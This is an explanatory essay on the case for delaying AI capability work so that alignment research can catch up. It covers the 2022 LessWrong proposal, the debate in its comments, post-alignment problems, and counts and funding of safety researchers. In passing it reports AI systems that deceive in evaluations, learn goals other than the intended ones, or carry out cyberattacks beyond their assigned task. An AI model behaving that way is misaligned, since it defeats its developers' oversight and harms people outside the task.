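# Buying time and adding effort when a field faces an unsolved problem

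## What the principle says and the words it uses

When a research field faces a dangerous problem that nobody can yet solve, its members can work on the problem themselves. They can also help others do more work on it by training newcomers, funding their research, or delaying the development that makes the problem urgent. Some writers, mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), argue that helping others in these ways should be the default, and that delay is the main way to do it. Biologists and climate scientists have debated versions of the same idea.

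Buying time means delaying a dangerous development to leave longer to solve the problem it poses. Adding effort is a broader term for increasing the total useful work on a problem, and buying time is one way to do that. A pause stops a defined kind of development for a set period or until some condition is met. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without stopping it.

In the AI case, the unsolved problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with aims that nobody chose. Such aims are a nuisance in a chatbot but could be catastrophic in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, or in superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at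 nearly all of that work. Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research, which includes alignment, makes them less likely to cause harm. People who want to buy time mostly want to slow capability research so that safety research can catch up.

### The argument in steps

Put as plainly as possible, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The problem is unsolved.
2. Nobody can be sure that their own approach will solve it.
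3. Somebody else might solve it, perhaps by a route that nobody has thought of yet.
4. So it makes sense to put other people in a position to try.
5. A delay does this for everyone at once.

No single text seems to set out the whole chain, and it has no founder. Its parts come from several writers, who disagree on some points.

For alignment, the first step is fairly safe, though people disagree about how far off a solution is. After about a decade of work on the hardest part of the problem, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) wrote in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that no one is remotely close to knowing how to look for a solution, and that stopping capability research matters more than joining the search. Benson-Tilsen now works on ways to raise human intelligence instead. Jan Leike, who heads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic,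 is more hopeful. Quoted in Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he expects researchers to improve their safeguards a little with each new model, so that they don't have to get everything right on the first try.

That kind of disagreement is an argument for the second step. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a discussion of how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should present its warnings about AI, includes the point that intelligent and careful people hold confident but very different estimates of how hard alignment is. On this view, the field probably lacks a good grip on the core issues, and the sensible response is to work hard on alignment and also slow down. The inference has a gap, because we can conclude from the disagreement that at least one camp is wrong, but not which one. The case for slowing down also needs the premise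 that too much haste would do far more harm than too much caution. Most people who fear extinction will readily grant that, but people who expect great benefits from AI may not.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* makes the most explicit case for moving from doing the work to enabling it. "Post-alignment problems" are the other grave problems AI may bring even if alignment succeeds, such as misuse, permanent mass unemployment and the moral standing of AI systems themselves. The essay argues that direct research will not settle these within a decade, since some resemble philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years. It recommends working to make solutions more likely, and considers four ways of doing so: research into which approach to take, a pause, the use of human-level AI as an assistant, and steering a future superintelligence towards good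 answers. It favours the pause, while expressing doubts about whether anyone can achieve one and whether it would help, and stronger doubts about the alternatives.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez state the last step most clearly in a 2022 proposal, where they point out that a one-year delay gives the entire alignment community an extra year. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* extends this point across fields, arguing that a moratorium gives more time for every problem, whereas a researcher who solves one leaves the others unsolved.

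### More people, abler people, more time

A researcher-year is one year of work by one researcher of average productivity. Suppose that ten such researchers have ten years before a dangerous machine arrives, and that making the machine safe takes 120 researcher-years. They will fail because they can complete only 100 researcher-years in that time. The field could recruit two more such researchers. It could also make the existing ten a fifth more productive through better training, better tools or, more ambitiously, greater intelligence. Or somebody could delay the machine by two years. Each of these changes would bring the total to 120.

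Suppose also that the core of the problem consists of three steps of four years each, and that nobody can begin a step before the previous one is finished. The core then takes twelve years however many people work on it. Calendar time of this sort is called serial time. The two recruits are no longer enough, because the field reaches its deadline with the third step half done. The two-year delay still works. The gain in ability just barely works if researchers who are a fifth more productive also finish each step a fifth faster, since three steps of three years and four months take ten years. But ability may not convert into speed so neatly, and some steps may consist of waiting for an experiment to end.

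The case for delay depends in large part on how much of alignment research is serial. If the work is easy to divide among many people, a field with money can make up for a short deadline by hiring. If it isn't, extra years are worth much more than extra staff. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* takes the second view of conceptual research in general, holding that more people can barely speed up progress that has to happen in sequence. The essay also applies this to capability research, as a reason to doubt that AGI is close, so the limit that slows safety research may also delay the danger.

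Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses a related limit in AI-run research, where running more copies at once may bring diminishing gains. It distinguishes the number of simulated researchers from their quality, which could improve if each one became more intelligent or developed better judgement about which research to pursue. The distinction also applies to human researchers, since a field may have many of them and still lack someone who would see which question to ask.

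Ability and time can also substitute for each other. The same *Views* essay argues that if people of enhanced intelligence could solve alignment and the rest of humanity could not do so in time, producing such people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen's 2026 reply to the objection that AGI will come too soon for genetic methods to help, generalises the point. If there is only one long-term way out of the danger, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending a pause by a year.

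Delaying the danger has one advantage over recruitment and training, because it doesn't require guessing which people will be useful or which approaches deserve money. The extra time goes to everyone, including people whose ideas look unpromising now. This doesn't settle whether one person does more good by trying to buy time than by doing direct research, which depends on how many people already work on each and how far one person can move the date.

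### What "default" concedes, and why some would call it a virtue

A default is what to do unless there is a specific reason against it. Calling the principle a default leaves room for cases where delay is wrong and for some people to continue direct work. A developer who wants to go ahead has to give a specific reason, such as a rival who will not stop or a solution that is ready to use. General faith in progress is not enough. Individual researchers also need a reason to continue direct work, though the burden on them is lighter. Larsen and colleagues exempt people with promising ideas about the core of alignment, who should keep pursuing them.

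The advice to enable other people also has exceptions. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), tsvibt (2025) argues that giving people more power to understand and change the world is very generally good, because they then get more of what they value and invent further ways to help each other. But tsvibt concedes that people also sell cigarettes and leaded petrol and do AGI capability research, and that more power would let them do more of this. In a field where more capable people may choose to build something dangerous, the advice is incomplete unless it specifies whom to enable and what to enable them to do.

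Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a similar view of restraint. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably hold back AI development a good deal, and he supports serious efforts to make that possible. He also thinks the downsides of the forms of restraint actually available could come to outweigh their benefits, even while misaligned AI remains a real danger. He rejects the advice that safety researchers should give up nearly all technical work to campaign for restraint.

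Some would call the habit of making room for others a virtue as well as a strategy, meaning that it is worth having even when it gains nothing. It appeals partly because it reflects modesty about one's own ideas. *Abstract advice* tells newcomers to doubt their cleverest proposals until they find the fundamental reason each one cannot work, and somebody who has done that a few times has grounds for wanting other people in the search. The habit also shows respect for other people, who may be more able and whose lives depend on the result, so they have a claim to take part in producing it. Finally, it keeps options open. Carlsmith compares preparing for restraint to building brakes. Preparing doesn't commit a society to slowing down, but a society that has never prepared may be unable to slow down when the evidence turns bad.

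The moral case can also count against delay. A person modest enough to doubt their own alignment research should also doubt their judgement that a delay will help, which is a forecast about companies, governments and rivals. Larsen and colleagues address a blunter objection, that problems get solved by people who try to solve them, not by people who avoid the hard part and hope for successors. They reply that existing researchers gain time too. That meets the objection as long as enough of those researchers are using the time to work on the hard part, rather than buying time for others.

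### Five questions to ask of any delay

If one developer stops and its competitors continue, they may build the dangerous technology almost as soon as it would have been built anyway. Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by a single developer from restraint by many. A single developer that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, but the time it gains is limited to that lead. Restraint by many needs an agreement or a regulator, and is hardest between countries. One source of leverage is compute, the chips and power used to train and run AI systems. Work on frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time, needs a lot of compute, and the chips come through a very specific supply chain.

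A country's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith illustrates this with invented figures for two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, rushing looks better because it lowers the risk and puts you in charge if things go well. If you expect the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so holding back can easily be the better choice even for a selfish country. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both sides can settle into restraint or both into racing, depending on what each believes about the other. Mutual restraint fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government will rush whatever the others do.

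Time gained by a pause may go unused. *FAQ* compares a pause without progress towards a lasting solution to bailing out a leaking boat without ever patching the hull. *The Long (Self-)Correction* goes further and disputes the idea that humanity's main problem is a shortage of time to think. It argues that people have flaws, including the lack of a workable moral framework, that only a long process could repair, and that this process might fail. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues that most people do not care about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so extra years might pass without anyone working on either. A badly designed pause can also keep people from using the time if it halts safety experiments along with everything else.

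The third question is whether work done in that time helps. Leike and Benson-Tilsen differ most sharply here. If researchers learn mainly from each new model, as Leike's remarks suggest, then halting new models also takes away part of what they study, and a pause at the wrong moment achieves little. *HIA and X-risk part 1* treats AGI as a problem with one attempt, where the first failure kills everyone. On that view, trial and error can't solve the part that matters, and people have to solve it through theory, which they can do while model development is paused. The two views could both be right about different parts of the problem, in which case a delay would help with some parts and not others.

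Slow remedies help only if they are ready before the catastrophe. In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, tsvibt (2022) supposes a plan that would end the danger once complete, and estimates the value of completing it *n* years sooner as roughly *f* × *n*, where *f* is the yearly probability of catastrophe around those years. *FAQ* gives an example using a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard of 5% a year, humanity has about a 13% chance of lasting 40 years and about an 8% chance of lasting 50, so a plan that saves the world in year 40 instead of year 50 lowers the total risk by about 5 percentage points. With a hazard of 10% a year, the gain is only about 1 point, because the catastrophe would almost certainly have happened by year 40. A pause that lowers the hazard in the early years increases the value of slow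 remedies.

The last question is whether the harms of delay are acceptable and fall on the right people. Delaying a dangerous technology also delays its benefits, and some people whom those benefits would have saved will die first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate this loss. Carlsmith accepts that delay harms people now alive and adds political risks. International restraint tends to concentrate power in whoever enforces it, and unwise restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Progress can also build up during a pause and then reach a society that has had no chance to adapt to it. The people who would lose most, such as patients waiting for a cure, seldom decide on the delay. This is hard to reconcile with the respect for other people's stake in the outcome that makes the principle attractive.

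## The 2022 proposal that alignment researchers should buy time

In November 2022, Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez wrote on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment field discusses its ideas, that they had changed their minds. A few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core of the alignment problem. Now they thought many of those people would do more good by delaying AGI. A copy of the post on a sister forum for people interested in doing good effectively, Akash's *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), drew separate comments, including a dispute about the numbers.

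Larsen and colleagues gave four reasons for buying time. A delay helps every alignment researcher at once, so its value grows with the size of the field. Some kinds of delay add time just before AGI arrives, when researchers can do the most with it. Many people are better suited to buying time than to alignment research. Efforts to buy time also have side benefits, because companies that take the danger seriously may cooperate more, accept the extra cost of safer designs and move some of their own staff into safety work.

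The 2022 proposal estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already buying time, and recommended 40–60%. For community-builders, who recruit and organise newcomers, it estimated about 10% and recommended 20–40%. These recommendations assumed that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years, that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work, and that the available ways of buying time were badly neglected.

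Most of the work they proposed was research and persuasion aimed at the staff of AI companies. In their model, companies slow down when their leaders and researchers worry about catastrophe and can do something practical about it. Such companies would do less capability research, publish less of it, make agreements with each other and hold back dangerous systems. One of their favourite examples was a project led by Beth Barnes to develop evaluations, which test whether a model might be dangerous and so could give a company a reason to delay its release. Another was a paper by Lauro Langosco and others showing that an AI system trained by trial and error can appear to learn one goal while learning a different one. Theorists had predicted this problem, but engineers would find it harder to dismiss once they had seen a working example.

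*Ways to buy time*, a follow-up by the same three authors, also suggested looking for flaws in the alignment methods that companies rely on, bringing company and outside researchers together, and promoting common safety standards. It said that one or two good teams would be enough to organise the meetings, but that five or more could usefully work on demonstrating failures. The authors wanted most newcomers to work on the projects that could do the least damage if done badly.

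### How much delay one person has to cause

Suppose that *N* researchers of average productivity are working on alignment. If another person works for a year to delay AGI and delays it by *d* years, the field gains *N* × *d* researcher-years, as long as all *N* keep working. If that person had done average alignment research for the year instead, the field would have gained one researcher-year. So working on delay does more good whenever *d* is greater than 1/*N*.

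For *N* = 300, the threshold is 1/300 of a year, or about 1.2 days. Three hundred was a common estimate of the field's size at the time, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also treats it as plausible. A reader, Emrik, set out this argument in the comments. No other single sentence had changed Emrik's mind as much as the claim that a year's delay gives everyone a year. Emrik later became much less optimistic about buying time but was still keen for people to look into it.

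The calculation assumes that all 300 people keep doing useful work, that an extra year is as productive as the years before it, and that companies don't make up the lost time later. It also assumes that the person who switches is an average researcher. Larsen and colleagues thought this last assumption understated the case for delay, because a few researchers produce most of the progress. They guessed that the best might be worth more than 50 to 100 median ones. If ten of the 300 were each worth 50 median researchers, the whole field would be worth 790 median researchers, and one median researcher would only need to cause about 11 hours of delay to break even. Emrik replied that people's ability to buy time may be just as uneven, because it depends on social influence, and a few people have most of that.

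Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would gain the field between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They were still revising the estimate when they published. In a field of 300 average researchers, the estimate implies that one person buying time for a year would delay AGI by about two to six days.

That return can't justify moving everyone, because people who leave research to buy time no longer use the time they buy. Suppose that *x* of the *N* researchers switch, and that each year of work by one of them delays AGI by *e* years. For every year originally left, the remaining *N* − *x* researchers now have 1 + *xe* years, so the total research is (*N* − *x*)(1 + *xe*). This is greatest when *x* = *N*/2 − 1/(2*e*), which never exceeds half the field. At the top of Larsen and colleagues' estimate, 120 of the 300 researchers should switch,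 or 40%. At the bottom, 50 should, or about 17%. The low end of their recommended range is therefore roughly the share that their most optimistic estimate supports. Unequal talent could justify a larger share, since little research is lost if the least productive people switch.

Linch, another commenter, doubted that one person could delay AGI by anywhere near a day. Linch guessed that about 30,000 people were working to advance AI capabilities and 300 on alignment, and concluded that buying time was, naively, 100 times less efficient than alignment research. One way to get that figure is to assume that a person who works on delay for a year cancels out one capability researcher's work. Progress then slows by one part in 30,000, which delays AGI by about 17 minutes over the year. An extra 17 minutes for each of 300 alignment researchers adds up to 0.01 researcher-years, so the person would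 have to be 100 times better at causing delay than assumed here to match a year of direct research.

This version assumes that progress is proportional to the number of people working on it and that all 30,000 are equally important. If progress depends largely on compute, removing one person may slow it by even less. If a few people decide what a company builds, persuading one of them may slow it far more. The headcounts were guesses, though the ratio matters more than the totals. Max Clarke suggested that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 advancing capabilities, which is the same ratio. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (Dickens, 2026) puts investment in capability research at about 100 times investment in alignment, though that compares resources rather than people.

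Emrik thought Linch was confused, because the number of people advancing capabilities affects the chances of success for both direct research and delay, and so cancels out of the comparison. Linch answered that delay would meet more resistance than direct research. Companies would gladly adopt a cheap solution to alignment, but they have every reason to resist being slowed down, and there are more people to persuade when more people have a stake in AGI. Emrik granted the point and added that a good argument can also reach more people in a larger field.

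The two calculations are compatible. Emrik's gives the delay a person needs to cause, and Linch's gives a guess at the delay one person can cause. Somebody could make up the difference by persuading 100 capability researchers to stop for a year, or ten to stop for ten years. But if one of those researchers moved into alignment and did average work there, each year would add one researcher-year of alignment work, 100 times the value of their absence from capability research. So on Linch's numbers, persuading researchers one at a time helps mainly by recruiting them to alignment. Buying time looks much better if one person's work can change what a whole company does, as an evaluation might if it stopped a release.

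### Why a year near the end may be worth more

A company about to release a very powerful model might catch it behaving deceptively in an evaluation, hold it back for a year and warn competitors. Larsen and colleagues thought such a year would be much more valuable for alignment research than a year in 2022. The alignment field had been growing, so more researchers would be available. They would understand the problem better and know how the dangerous system was built, which earlier researchers had to guess. They could also use AI assistants, which might plausibly make a year of alignment research 5 to 10 times as valuable.

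These advantages multiply. If the field had grown to 900 people by then, and AI made each of them five times as productive, one month of delay would yield 375 researcher-years, compared with 25 for a month in 2022. The growth and productivity figures are illustrative, but even modest increases make a large difference.

One reader asked how extra time could come "later", since any delay moves the date of AGI. Extra time comes later when it lengthens a later stage of AI development. Suppose a steady slowdown extends the time to AGI from ten years to eleven. The final tenth of development then takes about five weeks longer, and the rest of the extra year falls in earlier stages, when AI assistants are weaker and nobody knows the final design. If a company instead pauses for a year just before building AGI, the whole year falls in the last stage. Larsen and colleagues therefore thought that publishing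 less, or persuading capability researchers to change fields, would add serial time and let the field grow, but would not bring the benefits of AI assistance or of knowing the design.

Early delay can even use up time that would be worth more later. A commenter called Mau pointed out that if a careful company slows down now, it may have no lead left over careless ones when it reaches the dangerous stage. Mau thought the proposal should have put much more weight on buying time at the end, and on preparing standards, regulations and agreements that would take effect then.

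In an essay written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Toby Ord had given a more general reason for leaving some work until late. He argued that people are nearsighted about the future, so early researchers may address the wrong risk, address the right risk in the wrong way, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He made exceptions for work that sets a better course, improves people's skills or attracts others to the cause, because its benefits last longer if it is done early. He also noted that research requiring a long series of steps has to start early enough to finish in time, though he was least certain about this consideration. When Ord wrote, surveyed experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and nearsightedness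 matters less as the deadline approaches.

In the comments, Emrik raised another advantage of doing direct research early. A good technical idea spreads slowly through the field and makes everyone who learns it a little more effective, so an idea found early has more time to be useful. Emrik noted that outreach compounds in much the same way, and did not know how to balance the two.

Counting on time at the end is also risky. AI that speeds up alignment research will probably speed up capability research too, so the most productive stage may be the shortest. Larsen and colleagues' argument depends on AI assistants helping alignment more than capabilities, or on somebody being able to stop once those assistants exist. A company that stopped then would be shelving what might be its most valuable product, and its competitors would know roughly how to build the same thing.

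### Objections from the comments

The commenter habryka thought the world would get a lot worse if more people followed the advice, even though buying time was high on habryka's own list of things to do. In habryka's view, a community that spends most of its time on something close to political advocacy soon loses the ability to think clearly. Its members are tempted to exaggerate or lie, and honest people leave. Advocates also bend their arguments to suit academic papers, habryka argued, so readers end up believing that alignment means teaching moral philosophy to a machine, or that companies have already solved it. Some people who hear how powerful AGI will be also decide to help build it, to have a say in how it is used.

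Larsen and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They replied that the central arguments for concern were well supported, that most machine-learning researchers had never seriously engaged with them, and that talking to those researchers was a good way for the alignment field to discover its mistakes. In *Ways to buy time*, they accepted many of habryka's concerns and urged people to understand those concerns before starting. Their reply is convincing for long conversations with informed critics, but weaker for mass outreach, where the audience can't easily correct the speaker.

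Another reader asked why campaigners shouldn't sacrifice a little integrity when the world is at stake. One answer was that people give power to those they expect not to abuse it, so dishonesty is a poor way to gain power. Habryka added that somebody still has to solve alignment in the end, and a group that has learned to deceive itself will be bad at this.

Commenters also worried about advocates who don't know enough. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at an AI company, had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment, and judged that only two succeeded. He pointed out that InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, mostly did what its users wanted. Many had no good answer when he asked why a larger version wouldn't do the same. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could make a case he would not find clearly flawed. In response to *Ways to buy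 time*, he argued that large-scale outreach would therefore mean spreading false beliefs in the hope of slowing things down. He thought people who wanted to improve companies' standards or coordination should join the safety teams already working there.

Shah's test had one judge and a small sample. Someone who replied to him thought they could learn to make a convincing case in one to three months. Another reply was that some people are much better at explaining than at research. Shah agreed that the few people who could make the case well should divide the work according to their strengths, but he objected to sending hundreds of people to do it.

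Clarke argued that failed outreach may make machine-learning researchers less willing to listen to anyone else, whereas failed alignment research only wastes the researcher's time. RobertM replied that alignment research can also do harm, since efforts that began with alignment in mind have produced many advances in capabilities, and named OpenAI as the most obvious example. Larsen and colleagues themselves warned that many of their suggestions had serious downsides and would work only if carried out extremely well.

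Jan Kulveit objected that Larsen and colleagues had reinvented AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, apparently without finding out what people in that field already thought. Worse, he thought, anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor choice for the job. Larsen and colleagues had admitted that they knew the technical community much better than the governance one. Habryka defended them, saying that the governance field was still mostly confused and that many of its papers were political advocacy presented as research. Kulveit answered that strategists have to learn to read such papers anyway, because they show what people have an incentive to say.

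Mau suggested that newcomers spend about ten hours reading and ten hours in conversation before trying to contribute. As an example of what they might otherwise miss, Mau said that US competition law may forbid companies to make some of the agreements that would slow AI down. If so, persuading company leaders is not enough, and somebody also has to change the law or how officials enforce it.

Larsen said the strongest argument against buying time was that it might slow down only the most careful companies and let a less careful one build AGI first. The authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They preferred measures that slow everyone, such as a general reduction in publishing, and hoped outside audits would become so normal that new entrants would have to undergo them too. But they thought most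 of the danger came from nobody having a solution at all, so they were willing to accept a lower chance that the first company to build AGI would use a solution in exchange for a higher chance that one existed. Somebody who thinks alignment is fairly easy and the main danger is a reckless developer should make the opposite choice.

An alignment researcher commenting on *Ways to buy time* doubted that company researchers had much control, because when one company withholds a model, another soon releases an equally good one. This researcher would have put the effort into persuading users, managers and lawmakers.

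Larsen and colleagues had another reply to the objection that problems get solved by people who work on them. They said that winning over mainstream machine-learning researchers was itself one of the hardest problems in the field. They thought it was fairly easy to tell who was in the top 10–20% of junior alignment researchers, but extremely hard to tell which of the top 10% would become exceptional, so they wanted people who had tried for a while without promising ideas to switch to buying time. One commenter pointed out that the skills the post wanted for buying time, such as designing experiments and building on other people's ideas, are those of a good experimental researcher, and that alignment needs such people to test theorists' ideas. The commenter also thought that nearly half the field was already buying time by the post's broad definition.

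### Problems that remain after alignment

Michael Dickens applied similar reasoning to a longer list of problems in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. Besides misuse and mass unemployment, his list includes AI systems gradually taking over decisions from people, and moral mistakes that a very powerful civilisation might make permanent.

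A delay could do much more than research on a single problem. Suppose, for example, that there are five such problems, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, so that the chance of solving all five is about 3%. Research that raises one of them to 60% brings the total to just under 4%, while a delay that raises all five to 60% brings it to nearly 8%. But delay doesn't help with a problem nobody is working on, because *N* is zero and so *N* × *d* is also zero. Dickens knew of no one working full-time on how to get an advanced AI to do good philosophy, which he thought many of these problems would require.

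He thought the case for a pause was in one way stronger for these problems than for alignment. AI companies are trying to solve alignment, so an optimist can hope that they will succeed without a pause. The companies mostly ignore the other problems, apart from what he called a weak effort by Anthropic on a few of them. The case is weaker in another way, because an aligned superintelligence might handle these problems better than people would with more time.

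Dickens also considered a version of the time-at-the-end argument in which developers build human-level AI, stop there, and use it to solve the remaining problems before going further. He noted that this still requires a pause, which has to come before AI begins to improve itself very quickly. He expected AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy, so by default it would reach superintelligence before the philosophy was ready. He added that better philosophy might not be enough, since factory farming continues even though almost all moral philosophers think it is wrong.

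The essay's critics mostly questioned whether these problems are separate from alignment. calebp argued that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem that people could. A commenter on the LessWrong thread for *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* thought that a superintelligence with good enough values would probably solve the rest by itself. Dickens replied that people use "alignment" to mean either making an AI that works out what is right and does it, or making one that does what people want. He said that nearly everyone works on the second, and that such an AI will not fix problems that people don't care about.

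A researcher who posts as Tax Geek supported a global pause but had no idea what one person could do to bring it about. Tax Geek did know of some steps that might reduce the concentration of wealth and power. Linch's point also applies to individuals here, since a pause may be worth far more than anything one researcher can achieve directly, but that researcher may still do more good by staying at work.

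### What became of the 2022 assumptions

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues forecast AGI in 5 to 15 years, or between 2027 and 2037. Recent forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that Larsen later joined, lean towards the early part of that range. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's timelines had shortened slightly again. An automated coder is not AGI, but it would be the kind of assistant that the time-at-the-end argument relies on, and it could also speed up capability research.

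The companies that the 2022 proposal was aimed at have moved some way towards it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for slower capability progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His reasoning resembles the case for buying time near the end. He described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and said that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it for alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down. It would be hard to show that the 2022 proposal caused any of this. Amodei himself pointed to AI systems that help build their successors, and to an experiment in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned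 task.

People who want delay now disagree more about its length than they did in 2022, when the proposal's calculations started from a delay of a day or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research. American companies' lead over Chinese ones is much shorter. A lead of about six months, which was part of the 2022 proposal's answer to the worry about careless rivals, would not be nearly enough, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

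Larsen's career has moved in the same direction. After the 2022 posts he ran the Center for AI Policy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and then joined the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 he and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulating the pace of AI development in the United States. Mau had worried in 2022 that readers of the original post would overlook this kind of government action.

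## Recruiting more researchers to AI alignment

Recruiting more researchers adds effort directly and makes any later delay more valuable. Both benefits depend on whether the extra researchers produce extra progress, and people in the field disagree about that.

### Counting the field

The common estimate of 300 researchers matches a 2022 tally, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical workers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. The same author's update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. Both counts cover AI safety as a whole, which is broader than alignment.

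For the update, the author listed 70 technical organisations and made an intuitive guess at each one's staff count after checking its website, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The 67 organisations still active had an estimated 604 staff in total.

Some of the apparent doubling may come from better counting. The update's author fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical workforce, and at that rate a workforce of 604 would have been about 340 in 2022. But the author assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the year it was founded, which inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. One reader noticed that estimates for past years kept rising with each revision, and guessed that the true total was 50–100% higher than the latest count.

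Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 researchers were working full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and six times as many by 2025. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives figures for the companies alone. It reports that the firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. Although Glass.ai defined safety broadly and included people on temporary contracts, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figure too low. They declined to give their own.

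Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. Capability research has probably grown faster than safety research. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and one reader of the 2025 count guessed that the capability workforce was growing by 30–40% a year. If capability research grows by 35% a year and safety research by 21%, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher falls by about a tenth each year.

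### Fellowships and funders

Many new researchers enter through fellowships, which pay them to work on a project under an experienced supervisor. MATS, one of the best known, moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Its autumn fellows get ten weeks of mentoring, $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing and meals. An extra fellow costs the programme about $40,800.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He judged this quickly and partly by eye, and he could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. At that rate, MATS spends about $51,000 for each fellow who stays in the field. Each *additional* researcher costs more, because some fellows would have joined the field anyway, but Clay couldn't tell how many.

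By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That is more than three times the technical workforce in the 2025 count, and the field can't easily absorb so many. Most fellows are junior and need supervision, but experienced researchers who can supervise them are scarce, so organisations prefer to hire people who can already work alone. Adding supervisors would help more than adding places for beginners. Some of these supervisors could be research managers, who don't have to be outstanding researchers.

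Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant supporting Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also invites people to found new safety projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, planned to give away $20–40 million in 2026, according to Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*.

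Much larger sums may follow, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given. The founders have not promised it all to AI safety, but if even a small part goes there, the field will probably run short of supervisors and people able to judge proposals well before it runs short of money. Only about 30 to 60 people in the world work on AI safety grants.

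### Whether researchers add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large won't finish in about a quarter of the time. He has seen each newcomer with enough vision to lead research set off in a new direction. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known thinkers, do not speed each other up, and a third researcher like them would not speed up either one. Assistants and good administration might make one such leader twice as fast. Soares tried several times, without success, to get leading researchers to work in the same direction.

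He doesn't regard this as a mistake. There are a great many possible approaches and good intuitions are rare, so people who have them tend to pursue very different ones. But it means recruitment may do little to speed up a solution. In his simplest model, every leader's approach would work after 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join.

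Soares grants that real paths differ in length, so extra people help a little. How much they help depends on how the lengths are distributed. Suppose each path takes between 20 and 60 years, with every length equally likely. A single leader would need 40 years on average. With three leaders working separately, the quickest would finish after 30 years on average, and with nine, after 24, but adding more leaders could never bring the time below 20 years.

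Suppose instead that success depends on one insight, and that each researcher has a 1% chance of finding it in any year, however long they have already worked. One researcher would take 100 years on average, and ten would take about ten years. Adding researchers shortens the search almost proportionally, even though none of them helps any other. Soares's conclusion therefore requires both that researchers work separately and that each approach involves a long series of steps that nobody can skip.

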